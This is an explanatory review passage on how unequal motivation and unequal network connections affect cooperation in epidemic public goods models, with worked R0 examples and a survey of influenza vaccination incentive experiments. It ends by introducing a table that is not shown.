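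For enhancement factors below 5, the mixed population had more cooperators than one in which every cooperator contributed 2, but fewer than one in which every cooperator contributed 0.5. Whether inequality looks helpful or harmful therefore depends on which equal population it is compared with. Flores and colleagues prefer to compare it with the contribution that best sustains cooperation, about 0.4. By that standard, inequality could only reduce cooperation on the square lattice, but it did not reduce it on a triangular lattice.

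The largest contributors, not the smallest, reduced cooperation. At an enhancement factor of 4.77, players who contributed 2 died out when surrounded by defectors, but they survived next to players who contributed 0.5 and reduced the number of these smaller contributors. However, the study measures the share of players who cooperate. Because a player who contributes 2 supplies four times as much as one who contributes 0.5, a population with fewer cooperators could still produce more of the good.

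Players in this model copy both a neighbour's decision to cooperate and the size of the neighbour's contribution, so a low contribution is not a lasting trait the way a low infection cost is.

Amaral and Javarone (2020), in *Heterogeneity in evolutionary games*, modelled unequal risk perception as small random changes in the payoffs of two-player games. The changes differed between players and from one interaction to the next, and averaged zero. On a square lattice, they mostly increased cooperation and allowed it to survive where the temptation to defect would otherwise have eliminated it.

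The effect depended on which payoffs varied. Cooperation increased most when payoffs varied in encounters between two players who made the same choice. Amaral and Javarone suggest that clusters of cooperators can build on a lucky fluctuation, whereas clusters of defectors cannot because they produce nothing to share. When payoffs varied only in encounters between a cooperator and a defector, cooperation fell over a narrow range of payoffs. In that range, defecting against a cooperator earned a slightly lower payoff than cooperating with one, so players were not tempted to exploit cooperators.

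Both studies are consistent with the finding that lasting differences in infection cost can reduce cooperation. A person who underestimates a risk today and overestimates it tomorrow will not become a persistent defector. Amaral and Javarone's result suggests that variation in perceived risk is less dangerous when it is temporary, although they did not test this in an epidemic.

### Is an epidemic really a weakest-link problem?

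In the well-mixed example with a cut-off of 2, the disease dies out even though 200 people in every 1,000 take no precautions. The "weakest link" that Noori and colleagues describe is therefore not literal, since one person without precautions does not leave everybody unprotected.

The reversal also cannot happen under a strict minimum rule. Spreading motivation around the same average lowers the motivation of the least motivated member, so it can never raise the highest level that the group can sustain under that rule. At a cut-off of 6, both populations contain people who contribute nothing, so the minimum rule would give both populations equally poor protection. In the epidemic model, however, the unequal population has less than half as much infection as the other.

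The outcome depends on whether enough members fall below the cut-off to sustain transmission, which in the well-mixed population takes a share greater than μ/α_0. People with the highest infection costs take precautions first. If everyone is ranked from lowest to highest infection cost, the decisive person is 30% of the way up for a disease with μ/α_0 = 0.3, and 60% of the way up for a disease half as infectious. Lowering the infection cost of the person at the bottom makes no difference.

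A threshold rule is more realistic than a minimum rule. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) models protection that works for everyone, including defectors, once enough members help to run it. One of its examples is a disease surveillance network that needs a minimum number of participants. As under the minimum rule, one person acting alone achieves nothing, so a population in which everyone defects can stay that way however effective the protection would be.

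When the quorum is smaller than the whole group, the group can succeed despite some defectors, which it cannot do under the minimum rule. In groups of five that needed two protectors, a population of 45% protectors and 55% defectors was stable when protection removed 70% of the risk. A stricter quorum made such mixtures harder to sustain. Protection had to remove at least 53% of the risk with a quorum of two, and at least 83% with a quorum of four. Li and colleagues did not include a quorum of all five, which would have been a minimum rule.

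The threshold in epidemics is less sharp than this, because a precaution also protects the person who takes it, and each additional careful person lowers infection even before the disease disappears. The term "weakest link" fits best when precautions do little to protect people from their neighbours, as on Enright and Kao's simulated farms. Even there, the damage depended on how many farms were careless, not on how careless the worst one was.

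## How does unequal motivation differ from unequal network position?

Unequal infection costs lowered cooperation in the 2026 simulations, but unequal connections raised it. Noori and colleagues explain that people with low infection costs lack a reason to take precautions, whereas highly connected people (hubs) have a strong reason and also influence many others. Hubs also raise cooperation in public goods games without a disease, but for a different reason, and several objections to that older result do not apply to epidemics.

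### How a hub spreads cooperation

In 2008 Santos, Santos and Pacheco moved the linear public goods game onto networks. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) describes the rules. As in the epidemic model, members play one game centred on themselves and one centred on each neighbour, then compare their total payoff with a random neighbour's. Here they copy only neighbours who earned more, and are more likely to do so when the difference is larger. The most interesting results came from scale-free networks, in which most members have few links and a few hubs have many.

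A hub can earn a lot by playing many games, so its neighbours tend to copy it whether it cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, the neighbours who copy it contribute to pots that the hub shares, which raises its payoff further. If it defects, they stop contributing to those pots, so its payoff collapses and it becomes likely to copy a cooperator.

Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, followed this process in a two-person game with a similar temptation to defect. Each hub became surrounded by neighbours who made the same choice. In one run, the last defecting hub switched to cooperation after about 16,000 rounds. Its followers soon switched too, and cooperation across the network rose sharply.

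### A fixed cost per game or per person

Santos, Santos and Pacheco tried two ways of setting how much cooperators contribute. With a fixed cost per game, a cooperator contributes the full amount in every game, so a hub with 13 links, which plays in 14 games, contributes it 14 times. With a fixed cost per person, a cooperator splits a single contribution equally among their games, so the same hub puts one fourteenth into each.

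Suppose, for example, that a cooperating hub has 13 links, its neighbours have three links each, and one of those neighbours defects. The table shows how many of the other members must cooperate before the hub earns more than the defecting neighbour, when r = 1.5 and the contribution cost is 1.

| | Fixed cost per game | Fixed cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's total contribution | 14 | 1 |
| Net cost to the hub, after its share of the return | 9.0 | 0.64 |
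| Others who must cooperate for the hub to earn more | 84% | 24% |

With a fixed cost per person, the neighbours contribute a quarter as much to each game, and the hub contributes a fourteenth as much. The hub still collects from 14 games, so it can do well even when cooperators are fairly rare. A cooperator with only three links lacks this advantage. Under either scheme, it always earns less than a defecting neighbour with three links and equally cooperative surroundings.

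With a fixed cost per person, a defecting hub at first does even better than a cooperating one, earning 4.0 instead of 3.4 when everyone else cooperates. Its payoff falls to 2.4 when its 13 neighbours copy it, and to zero when their other neighbours defect as well.

In the 2008 simulations, when cooperators paid a fixed cost per person, cooperation on scale-free networks became viable at an r of 0.3 times the average group size, less than half the level a lattice requires. Cooperators could take over a scale-free network completely at values of r too low for any cooperation on a network where everyone has the same number of connections.

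Later studies that Perc and colleagues review also suggest that hubs help because they can cooperate and still do well. Cooperation fell when hubs had to contribute more than others or were mostly linked to other hubs. It rose when members with few links contributed the most or when hubs received the largest share of each pot.

### Epidemics on lattices, random networks and scale-free networks

Noori and colleagues had cooperators bear the cost of cooperating in every game, the scheme that helps hubs less. They compared a square lattice of 1,024 people with a random network and a scale-free network, each with 1,000 people. All three networks averaged four links per person, and everyone had an infection cost of 10.

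With α_0 at 0.5, cooperators eradicated the disease at a lower enhancement factor on the scale-free network than on the random one. On the lattice, the disease prompted cooperation that was often too weak to eradicate it. Near the point of eradication, the disease could persist in some runs and die out in others with identical settings. The range over which this happened was narrower in larger networks.

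When Noori and colleagues instead held r at 1.5 and varied α_0, the disease took hold at a lower α_0 on networks with more unequal connections. Cooperation therefore also began at a lower α_0, and it reached higher levels.

Adding links for everyone similarly increased cooperation and reduced disease in the combined model, even though more links normally help a disease spread and make cooperation in a public goods game harder. On scale-free networks with many links per person, cooperators could eradicate even a highly infectious disease, but it persisted on random networks.

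The comparison with the lattice does not isolate the effect of equal connections. Everyone on a lattice has four links, but those links are also local, so the same people meet in several groups. A network that gave everyone four randomly chosen neighbours would isolate the effect better. The comparison between the random and scale-free networks is more informative, because neither has the lattice's local neighbourhoods.

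Noori and colleagues also ran the model on two real networks. One came from a survey of friendships among 134 students at a high school in Marseille, who had about six links each. The other came from wearable sensors that recorded face-to-face contacts among 410 people at a science gallery in Dublin, who averaged 13.5 links each. On both networks, the disease increased cooperation when r was low, and infections fell when α_0 was high. These results show that the feedback between disease and cooperation also occurs on realistic networks. They are weaker evidence about the effect of hubs, because Noori and colleagues did not compare these networks with ones that had the same size and average number of links but more equal connections.

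### Why a hub's precautions protect so many people

Noori and colleagues base their explanation on the basic reproduction number, R0, which is roughly how many people an early case infects. The disease can spread if R0 is above 1. For a network whose links are otherwise random, they use:

R0 = (α_0/μ) × (mean k² / mean k)

The first factor measures how easily the disease passes along one link before the infected person recovers. The second is the average number of links held by a person reached by following a random link. This is higher than the average across everyone when connections are unequal, because someone with 13 links is at the end of more links than someone with three. Hubs are therefore more likely to catch the disease, and then have more people to pass it to.

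Suppose everyone in one network has four links, while in another 90% of people have three and 10% have 13, so the mean is four in both. The last row of the table is for a precaution that protects completely.

| | Everyone has 4 links | 90% have 3 links, 10% have 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean k² | 16 | 25 |
| Mean k² / mean k | 4 | 6.25 |
| α_0/μ above which the disease spreads | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| R0 when α_0/μ = 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
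| R0 if the best-connected 10% take precautions | 1.44 | 0.81 |

Without precautions, the disease spreads more easily on the unequal network. If the hubs take precautions, it dies out there even though 90% of people do nothing. On the equal network, 37.5% of people would have to take precautions for the disease to die out. In the formula for R0, each unprotected person adds the square of their number of links to the total, so protecting one hub lowers R0 about 19 times as much as protecting someone with three links.

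The formula overestimates the number of new infections, because one of a newly infected person's links leads back to whoever infected them, who is usually still ill. Correcting for this would make the proportional difference between the two networks larger. In very large scale-free networks of the kind Noori and colleagues discuss, mean k² grows without limit and even a barely infectious disease can spread, but a network of 1,000 people still has a threshold.

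The calculation shows how much hubs could achieve by cooperating, but not that they do cooperate. To support that claim, Noori and colleagues argue that hubs protect themselves because they face the greatest risk. The main text of their paper gives no separate figures for cooperation among hubs, just as it gives none for hubs' infection costs.

### The two mechanisms compared

| | Unequal infection costs | Unequal connections |
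|---|---|---|
| Who is most exposed? | Anyone who takes no precautions; low-cost members just lose less when ill | Hubs, because they have more contacts |
| Who is copied? | Low-cost defectors, whose payoffs stay high even when they are ill | Healthy hubs, if playing many games pays well |
| Whose choice matters most? | No individual's; the number of defectors matters | The hubs' |

When people have unequal connections, those with the most reason to take precautions also protect the most others by taking them, but when infection costs are assigned at random, people with a lot to lose are no better placed to stop the disease than anyone else. They also cannot make up for careless members by doing more, because each person in the model either cooperates or does not, so someone with an infection cost of 10 cooperates no more than someone with a cost of 5.

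This suggests that unequal connections help only if the people with more influence also face more risk, which is not always the case. With influenza, for example, well-connected people often have little at stake.

Noori and colleagues' layered networks provide some evidence for this. Two networks linked the same people, one for the disease and one for the public goods game, so a hub in one could have few links in the other. When the disease spread on a scale-free network and people played the game on a random one, there was less cooperation and more disease than when either network served both purposes. Swapping the two networks had a similar effect. Noori and colleagues expect the same result even if both networks have the same number of hubs, as long as the hubs are different people.

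In practice, people may copy friends or colleagues they rarely meet in person but catch diseases from strangers on a train. A person whom many others copy then has no special reason to be careful, and a person who could infect many others has little influence on their behavior.

### A hub's position also changes its motivation

Unequal motivation and unequal position are not fully separate in this model. An infected member incurs the infection cost in every game they play. At a cost of 10 per game, a hub with 13 links loses 140 over 14 games, while a member with three links loses 40 over four. The cost per game is the same for everyone, but a hub loses more from an infection and is also more likely to catch one.

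A hub loses more from an infection because it takes the loss in every game it plays, but it also bears the contribution cost in every game. For members who calculate, these two multiples almost cancel out, so the hub's main reason to cooperate is its greater exposure. They would no longer cancel if the model counted the loss from an infection only once.

Suppose someone with three links and no precautions is infected 20% of the time. The odds of being infected rise roughly in proportion to the number of contacts, so a hub with 13 links would be infected about 52% of the time. With r = 1.5, a contribution cost of 1 and fully effective precautions, the break-even infection costs are:

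| How the costs are charged | Member with 3 links | Hub with 13 links |
|---|---|---|
| Both in every game, as in the model | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Both once per person | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Contribution in every game, infection once | 12.5 | 17.3 |

In the first two rows, the hub has more reason to cooperate than the other member. In the third row, the hub has less reason to cooperate, even though it is infected more than twice as often, because it has to take so many precautions.

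Which row is realistic depends on the precaution. Vaccination costs a person much the same however many people they meet, and they fall ill only once at a time, so the second row fits. Social distancing can have a cost at every meeting, which is closer to the third row. But someone with many contacts may lose more from an illness because they have to cancel more meetings, as the model assumes. Whether hubs have the strongest motivation therefore depends on the precaution as well as the network.

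The size of the hub's loss matters even less in the simulations, where members copy each other. A loss of 40 already makes an infected defector copy almost any healthy cooperator, so a loss of 140 adds little. As with unequal infection costs, a member's own stakes have no influence while it is healthy. At r = 1.5 and the noise level in Noori and colleagues' first paper, if half of the others cooperate, a healthy cooperating hub that compares itself with a healthy defecting neighbour will almost certainly start defecting.

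Hubs in the epidemic model can still become cooperators more readily than others, because a defecting hub is ill more often and so is more likely to be ill when it compares payoffs. An infected hub has the lowest payoff in its neighbourhood and copies others, whereas in the 2008 model others copy hubs because hubs earn more.

Researchers could test this account by charging the infection cost once per person and recording cooperation separately for people with few and many links. If exposure is the cause, people with many links should still cooperate more.

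### When playing many games does not pay

The 2008 result assumes that playing more games is an advantage. Masuda questioned this assumption for two-person games in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (2007), where he charged players a fee for every game, whether or not they cooperated. He compared scale-free networks of 5,000 players, who had eight neighbours on average, with random networks in which everyone had exactly eight. Before the fee, two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned slightly more than 1 from a cooperator, and everyone else earned nothing.

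| Fee per game | What happened on scale-free networks |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | Hubs earned the most, and cooperation spread from them |
| 0.24 to about 2 | Players with few links earned more than hubs, and most or all of the advantage for cooperation disappeared |
| Above about 2 | Players with few links lost the least and kept their initial choices for a very long time, while hubs followed them |

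The fee made no difference on the networks with equal connections because everyone paid the same total. A fee of 1 removed the advantage of the scale-free networks. With the highest fees, about half of the players still cooperated after 5,000 generations, but only because half had started as cooperators and little had changed since. Masuda expects cooperation to fall eventually.

His result shows that hubs lead when the average payoff from a game is positive and follow when it is negative. He suggests that it is negative in many real situations, including environmental problems and political conflicts, where people cannot avoid taking part and the best outcome is only the least bad one.

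An epidemic resembles Masuda's model with a fee that applies only to infected people. Hubs who take no precautions are infected most often, so the fee falls mainly on them and pushes them towards cooperation. Masuda's objection therefore weakens the claim that hubs lead by earning more, but it does not rule out that exposure makes them cooperate. A fee for every contact, sick or healthy, would be a harder test for the epidemic model, but the 2026 simulations did not include one.

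### Averaging payoffs instead of adding them

A similar objection is that people in the 2008 model judge success by total payoff, so a hub can look successful just by playing more games. If they compared the average payoff per game, a hub would not have this advantage.

Szolnoki and colleagues gradually switched from total to average payoffs on scale-free networks. With total payoffs, cooperators dominated across the whole range tested, in which a defector earned between 1 and 2 from a cooperator. With average payoffs, cooperators nearly died out once a defector earned more than 1.2, similar to the result on networks where everyone has the same number of connections.

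As long as totals counted even slightly, choices spread mainly from hubs, which have many links, to members with few, and most hubs remained cooperators. Choices spread mainly from members with few links only when averages alone counted. But as averages gained weight, hubs switched choices more often, so they could not keep a group of cooperators together for long.

Those simulations began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, started with only defectors and let cooperators appear through occasional random switches. Members again cooperated much more when they compared totals than when they compared averages. The gap narrowed as the average number of links rose from 4 to 16, because cooperation fell when members compared totals and rose when they compared averages. A rare cooperator with more links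 meets more defectors, but is also more likely to find another cooperator.

In most of these two-person games, a cooperator who meets a defector neither gains nor loses anything. Ichinose and Sayama repeated their experiment with a cost that cooperators always bore, as in the linear public goods game. Cooperation then dropped sharply and survived only at the lowest benefit they tested. Results from games without this unavoidable cost may therefore exaggerate how much hubs help cooperation on public goods.

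Noori and colleagues add up payoffs rather than averaging them, so these findings raise a doubt about their result too. Averaging would remove the advantage a healthy hub gets from playing many games, but it would not change how often a hub falls ill. An infected defector would still lose 10 per game on average and have reason to copy a healthy cooperator. Hubs could therefore still be beneficial in an epidemic if payoffs were averaged, though perhaps less so.

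### Hubs in small groups

Network models of this kind also assume that a hub with 13 neighbours runs a public goods game for all 14 people. In reality, someone may have hundreds of colleagues but work with only a few at a time. Gómez-Gardeñes, Vilone and Sánchez (2011), in *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities*, therefore kept every group at three, four or five members and varied only how many groups each person joined. In one type of network, a few people joined very many groups, while in the other, most people joined a similar number.

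With a fixed cost per game, cooperation began at about the same enhancement factor in both networks, roughly half the group size. Above that point, cooperation was considerably higher in the more equal network. With a fixed cost per person, hubs still helped cooperation start at a much lower enhancement factor, about 0.2 times the group size. But in groups of four or five, the more equal network had more cooperation once the enhancement factor was high.

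The results changed under other copying rules. When people chose whom to copy in proportion to payoffs, hubs made no difference with a fixed cost per game and helped a little with a fixed cost per person. When everyone always copied their most successful neighbour, the more equal network reached full cooperation sooner under both cost schemes.

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues conclude that part of the 2008 effect came from unequal group sizes rather than from hubs themselves. This matters for the 2026 model, which uses the same kind of groups and a fixed cost per game. But the disease in that model spreads along individual links, so a hub's exposure would stay high even if its games were small.

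The effect of unequal connections may also depend on whether the network changes. In *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) note that earlier findings suggest unequal connections hinder cooperation on fixed networks, the opposite of the 2008 result. They report that unequal connections can promote cooperation when links change over time. They study whether cooperation takes over an entire population, while Noori and colleagues measure its average level, so the findings are not directly comparable.

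### Who gains when hubs promote cooperation?

More cooperation does not always leave everyone better off. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, showed that the outcome depends on how members produce and share a good. They compared three arrangements, where b is a benefit and c a cost:

| What a producer pays | What the neighbours receive | Can producers spread when b is less than c? |
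|---|---|---|
| c for each neighbour | b each | No |
| c once | An equal share of a single b | Yes, on some networks |
| c once | b each | Yes, on some networks |

Their analysis supports the basic claim that hubs can promote cooperation. When members compared payoffs with one random neighbour, natural selection could favour producers on unequal networks, but never on networks where everyone occupied an equivalent position. This result assumes that payoffs only weakly influence whom people copy.

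The second arrangement can have very unequal results. In a star-shaped network of 500 people, one person in the centre is linked to all the others, who are linked to nobody else. If b is 2, c is 1 and everyone produces the good, the central person receives 2 from each of the other 499, for a net gain of 997. The others divide the centre's 2 among themselves and each lose almost 1. Copying still favours this outcome because the most successful person in the network is a producer. In simulations with stronger copying, the population spent up to about 66% of its time in this state.

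The same can happen on a less extreme network. McAvoy and colleagues examined a network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers. Under the second arrangement, producers could spread once b was about 2.6 times c. At that ratio, 75 of the scientists were worse off than if nobody had produced anything. b had to reach 34 times c before everyone gained.

This concern applies to some precautions but not others. A mask that costs its wearer the same however many people are around, and protects every contact, resembles the third arrangement, in which nobody ends up worse off as long as b is above c. In the epidemic model, cooperators contribute in every game, and if everyone cooperates, each healthy person gains 0.5 per game at r = 1.5. Everyone healthy then benefits, but a hub with 13 links earns 7 while someone with three links earns 2.

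Asking central members to give more, in order to correct the imbalance, can make it much harder for cooperation to spread. McAvoy and colleagues considered a network with a small, tightly linked centre and many outsiders connected only to it. Others copy the central members because they have higher payoffs. If the central members contribute enough for the outsiders to gain too, they lose much of that advantage, and others become less likely to copy them.

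## What if those who spread the most harm have the least to lose?

In the epidemic model, hubs have a good reason to take precautions because they catch the disease more often than other people. Seasonal influenza doesn't fit this pattern. Elderly people are the most likely to die of it, but Li, Taylor and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stimulating Influenza Vaccination via Prosocial Motives* that younger people do a disproportionate share of the spreading and seldom become severely ill. The people whose vaccination would do the most to protect others therefore have the weakest personal reason to get vaccinated.

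The harm to the group can be large. Suppose half of a population is young and half elderly, and only the young pass the disease on. If no young person is vaccinated, 30% of the young are infected at any time, as in the SIS model with μ/α_0 = 0.7. An elderly person's risk is a third of that, or 10%. Infection costs a young person 2 and an elderly person 20, while vaccination costs 1 and protects completely.

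An unvaccinated young person expects to lose 0.6 and an unvaccinated elderly person expects to lose 2, so vaccination is worth the cost only for the elderly. The table compares the result of these individual choices with the outcome that is best for the group. The last column adds the average loss of a young person to that of an elderly person.

| | Young vaccinated | Elderly vaccinated | Young infected | Combined loss |
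|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets vaccinated | 0% | 0% | 30% | 2.6 |
| Everyone follows self-interest | 0% | 100% | 30% | 1.6 |
| Best for the group | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0.3 |

Vaccinating 30% of the young would eliminate the disease, so the elderly would need no vaccine. But each young person who got vaccinated would give up 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.6, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

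In this example, self-interest leads to more than three times as many vaccinations as the group needs, because the wrong people get vaccinated. *Statistical physics of vaccination*, a 2016 review, gives the general result that average uptake under self-interest is always lower than the level that is best for the community, unless self-interest already leads everyone to get vaccinated. The example shows that this need not hold when some people spread the disease much more than others. A health authority that looked only at total uptake would then miss the problem.

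### Influenza models with several age groups

Galvani, Reluga and Chapman (2007) compared the two kinds of outcome for influenza in the United States. At the time, the Centers for Disease Control recommended vaccinating the elderly first because they were more likely to die. This matched self-interest, since the elderly had the most to gain. The model's results instead supported vaccinating children. According to Scientific American, the researchers calculated that vaccinating most young people would virtually eliminate influenza and reduce deaths among both the elderly and the young.

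For the study, Galvani also surveyed about 600 employees of a New Jersey university, half of them 65 or over, on their views of flu shots, according to HealthEngine's *To contain flu epidemic vaccinate children not the elderly*.

Shim, Meyers and Galvani (2011), in *Optimal H1N1 vaccination strategies based on self-interest versus group interest*, applied the same approach to the 2009 influenza pandemic, using five age groups. For each group k, they calculated the expected payoff from getting vaccinated, U_vac,k, and from not doing so, U_nonvac,k. Both depend on how many people of every age get vaccinated. If some members of a group get vaccinated and others do not, self-interest is satisfied when:

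U_vac,k = U_nonvac,k

At equilibrium, no one can do better by changing their own choice. Universal vaccination can't be an equilibrium in this model, because a single person who refused would avoid the cost and still be safe. Shim and colleagues found the best outcome for the population by choosing the five vaccination rates that maximised everyone's combined payoff.

The model measured payoffs in dollars. The vaccine was free, but getting vaccinated cost $20 in time and travel, plus about $2 for the risk of side effects. An illness without medical care cost $201 for people under 65 and $327 for older people, and a death cost about $1.05 million at any age. The model predicted that without vaccination, 57% of people aged 5 to 24 would be infected, compared with 43% of those aged 25 to 49 and 14% of those 65 and over.

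Adults aged 25 to 49 had the strongest self-interested incentive to get vaccinated, although another group had the highest infection rate. Preschool children came next if the vaccine arrived before the pandemic peaked, and adults aged 50 to 64 if it arrived at the peak. The best plan for the population covered everyone aged 5 to 64, whatever the timing.

People aged 5 to 24 had less incentive to get vaccinated than their infection rate suggests, probably for two reasons. The disease was least likely to kill patients under 17, and it peaked first among school-age children and young adults, so many of them would already have been immune when the vaccine arrived.

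Many elderly people already had some immunity to the pandemic strain from earlier infections, and the median age of patients in hospital was 27, compared with 75 to 79 in seasonal influenza. The age group with the least to lose can therefore change from one strain to another, so a policy designed for seasonal influenza may target the wrong people in a pandemic.

### Changing only what players have to lose

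These models assume that people follow their incentives. Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, tested this assumption with 269 Rutgers University students, who played a game in groups of eight to ten. A computer randomly assigned each student the role of a "young" or an "elderly" player for all 24 rounds. In each round, players decided at the same time whether to buy a vaccine against a simulated flu.

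Both types of player added equally to herd immunity, so the experiment isolates the effect of having more to lose. If infected, an unvaccinated young player lost 100 points, while an unvaccinated elderly player lost 150 when the disease was mild and 400 when it was severe. The vaccine cost 20 or 60 points. It halved both the risk of infection and the loss from it, so a vaccinated player's expected loss from infection was a quarter of an unvaccinated player's at the same level of uptake. The following table, calculated from these numbers, shows how high the risk of infection had to be before the vaccine was worth buying.

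| Player | Vaccine costs 20 | Vaccine costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 27% | 80% |
| Elderly, mild disease | 18% | 53% |
| Elderly, severe disease | 7% | 20% |

Young players, who had little to lose, still bought the vaccine in 47% of their decisions, compared with 62% for elderly players. The difference is modest, given that a severe infection cost an elderly player four times as much.

Some of those purchases were sensible even for a selfish player. In the high-risk rounds, an unvaccinated player's chance of infection fell from 70% to 10% once seven in ten players were vaccinated. In the low-risk rounds, a similar drop came at two in ten. In a group of ten, a young player gained by getting vaccinated if fewer than seven others did so in the high-risk rounds, or fewer than two in the low-risk rounds. Average uptake was 67% in the high-risk rounds, close to the 70% that self-interest would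 support, but 40% in the low-risk rounds, about twice the 20% needed for the drop in risk.

Caution alone would produce some unnecessary vaccinations, because players could not agree on which two of them should get vaccinated, and an elderly player who wrongly relied on the others could lose 400 points. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the excess to altruism.

Ibuka and colleagues also looked for free-riding by checking how players responded to the vaccination rate in the previous round. As the share of other players vaccinated rose from none to all, a player's chance of getting vaccinated fell by 19 percentage points. The drop was about 20 points for both young and elderly players. Having less to lose therefore made players less likely to get vaccinated, but no more likely to free-ride when others did.

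Players responded less to other people's vaccinations than self-interest would predict. In the high-risk rounds, a player's estimated chance of getting vaccinated was 83% if nobody else had done so in the previous round and still 57% if everybody else had. A player who expected everybody else to get vaccinated again would have had almost nothing to gain from the vaccine.

Each earlier infection also raised a player's chance of getting vaccinated by about 7 percentage points, while the number of other players infected had no clear effect once the analysis took uptake into account. This resembles the copying model, in which people mostly start taking precautions after becoming ill. If real people behave this way, those who rarely notice an infection will seldom have the experience that prompts others to act.

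Even the worst infection cost an elderly player only $2, since two points were worth one cent. These players were students told to play as elderly people, and they had a table giving the exact risk at each level of uptake. The experiment shows how people respond to clear incentives, but it leaves out the fears and mistaken beliefs that affect decisions about real vaccines.

### When the young also spread more

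In *Using Game Theory to Examine Incentives in Influenza Vaccination Behavior*, Chapman, Li and colleagues (2012) gave players roles closer to those in real influenza. Young players added more to herd immunity, while elderly players suffered more from infection. Rutgers University reports that 287 undergraduates took part, each starting with 4,000 points and losing some for every vaccination or infection. The experimenters paid half the groups according to each player's own points and the other half according to the group's total.

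When players were paid individually, more elderly than young players got vaccinated, as self-interest predicts. When they were paid as a group, more young than elderly players did, and groups finished with more points. The payment rule reversed this pattern even though each player's ability to spread the disease stayed the same.

Under group payment, an elderly player's infection reduced the young players' own earnings, so they may have protected others to earn more rather than out of greater altruism. The comparison is better evidence that they understood how to help than that they wanted to. Chapman found it "a little disappointing" that people did not protect others without the incentive.

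She also noted that behaviour was much less extreme than the theory predicted. The group's total would have been highest if all the young players and none of the elderly had got vaccinated, but some young players didn't and some elderly players did. People with little at stake sometimes pay to protect others, and those with a lot at stake are reluctant to depend on them.

### Health workers with nothing to lose

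In both games, young players lost something when they were infected. Böhm, Betsch and colleagues (2016) removed even that incentive to vaccinate in *Exploring and Promoting Prosocial Vaccination*. They asked 867 people in the United States and South Korea to imagine being one of ten health workers on a ward with 20 patients. Each worker started with 10 health points and lost an average of 3 from vaccination, including side effects, but none from infection.

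Patients had 5 points each and could not get vaccinated. If too few workers got vaccinated, every patient lost 4 points. Preventing this loss took seven of the ten workers in one version and all ten in the other. A selfish worker would refuse in both versions, even though protecting the patients would raise the ward's combined points from 120 to 179 in the first and to 170 in the second.

Most people chose vaccination anyway (94% of the South Koreans and 83% of the Americans). Their choices did not differ significantly whether the ward needed seven or all ten workers to be vaccinated. Requiring all ten would have left patients much less likely to be protected, because under this strict weakest-link rule a single unvaccinated worker makes the whole group fail. The next table shows how often randomly formed groups would succeed if workers got vaccinated at these rates.

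| Country | At least seven of ten get vaccinated | All ten get vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | More than 99% | 54% |
| United States | 93% | 16% |

Widespread goodwill is therefore enough to protect patients when a group can tolerate a few refusals, but not when it needs everyone.

The health workers were also more likely to get vaccinated if they expected others to do so, whereas Ibuka's players became less likely to as uptake rose. The rules of the games may explain this difference. When all ten workers had to take part, one person's vaccination was useless unless the others joined in, but in Ibuka's game high uptake by others made a player's own vaccination unnecessary. Another possible explanation is that people who had already decided to get vaccinated assumed that others would do the same.

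Böhm and colleagues give reasons not to expect such high uptake in practice. In the game, patients were certain to suffer extreme harm if the group missed its target, whereas in a real hospital the risk falls gradually as more staff get vaccinated. Vaccination also protects real workers themselves, which should make them more willing, yet their uptake in Europe was below 32%, far lower than in the game. South Korea came closer, with about 82% of its health workers vaccinated.

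Part of the gap may come from how the game presented the choice. Participants learned exactly what would happen to the patients, and Böhm and colleagues do not describe any payment linked to health points, so participants may have given up little by being altruistic. Real health workers may not know they are a danger to anyone. In one influenza season, blood tests showed that 23% of staff at four British clinics had been infected, but most of those infected reported only mild illness or no symptoms.

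### How much do people care about infecting others?

Shim, Chapman and colleagues tried to measure how much concern for others motivates vaccination in *The influence of altruism on influenza vaccination decisions* (2012). They asked 427 university employees how much they worried about catching influenza and about giving it to others, both with and without vaccination. According to Yale Scientific, they concluded that self-interest accounted for 75% of the motivation for vaccination and altruism for 25%. These percentages are the relative weights of the two motives, not the shares of employees who held them.

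Giving a weight of 25% to everyone's combined payoff could make a considerable difference to whether young people vaccinate. In the example at the start of this section, vaccinating one more young person reduces the number of young people infected at any time by one. This saves the young 2 and, if the elderly are unvaccinated, saves the elderly about 6.7. A young person who gives the other 75% of the weight to their own payoff would then value vaccination at 2.6, well above its cost of 1, although the personal benefit is only 0.6.

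The result changes if all the elderly are already vaccinated. A young person's vaccination then helps only the young, so its value falls to 0.95 and the same person would refuse. By protecting themselves first, the elderly can remove the main reason for the young to get vaccinated, leaving the group with the outcome that is worse overall. Real vaccines protect incompletely, so some of that reason would remain.

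The 25% estimate is uncertain. It rests on what people said about their worries, and someone who worries about infecting others may just be more worried about influenza in general. University employees may also differ from the wider population. But like the experiments, the estimate suggests that some people will give something up to protect others, though personal risk still has a strong influence.

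### When do well-connected people protect the group?

People with many contacts have a reason to take precautions if an infection would hurt them about as much as anyone else. *Erratic Flu Vaccination Emerges from Short-Sighted Behavior in Contact Networks* models people who base their vaccination decisions on past epidemics and finds that those with many contacts get vaccinated while those with few do not.

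In an earlier example, a hub with 13 links was infected 52% of the time without precautions, while a member with three links was infected 20% of the time. Because the hub's risk is 2.6 times as high, it has the stronger reason to get vaccinated even if infection harms it somewhat less. But if infection harms the hub less than about 38% as much as it harms the other member, the other member has the stronger reason.

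If hubs lack that reason, the damage can be much greater than when the unmotivated members are scattered at random. The table applies the formula for R0 at different levels of uptake to the network in which 90% of people have three links, 10% have 13, and α_0/μ = 0.4, assuming fully effective precautions. The uptake levels of 62% and 47% are the rates for Ibuka's elderly and young players, 32% is the upper limit for European health workers, and 83% comes from the Americans in the health-worker game.

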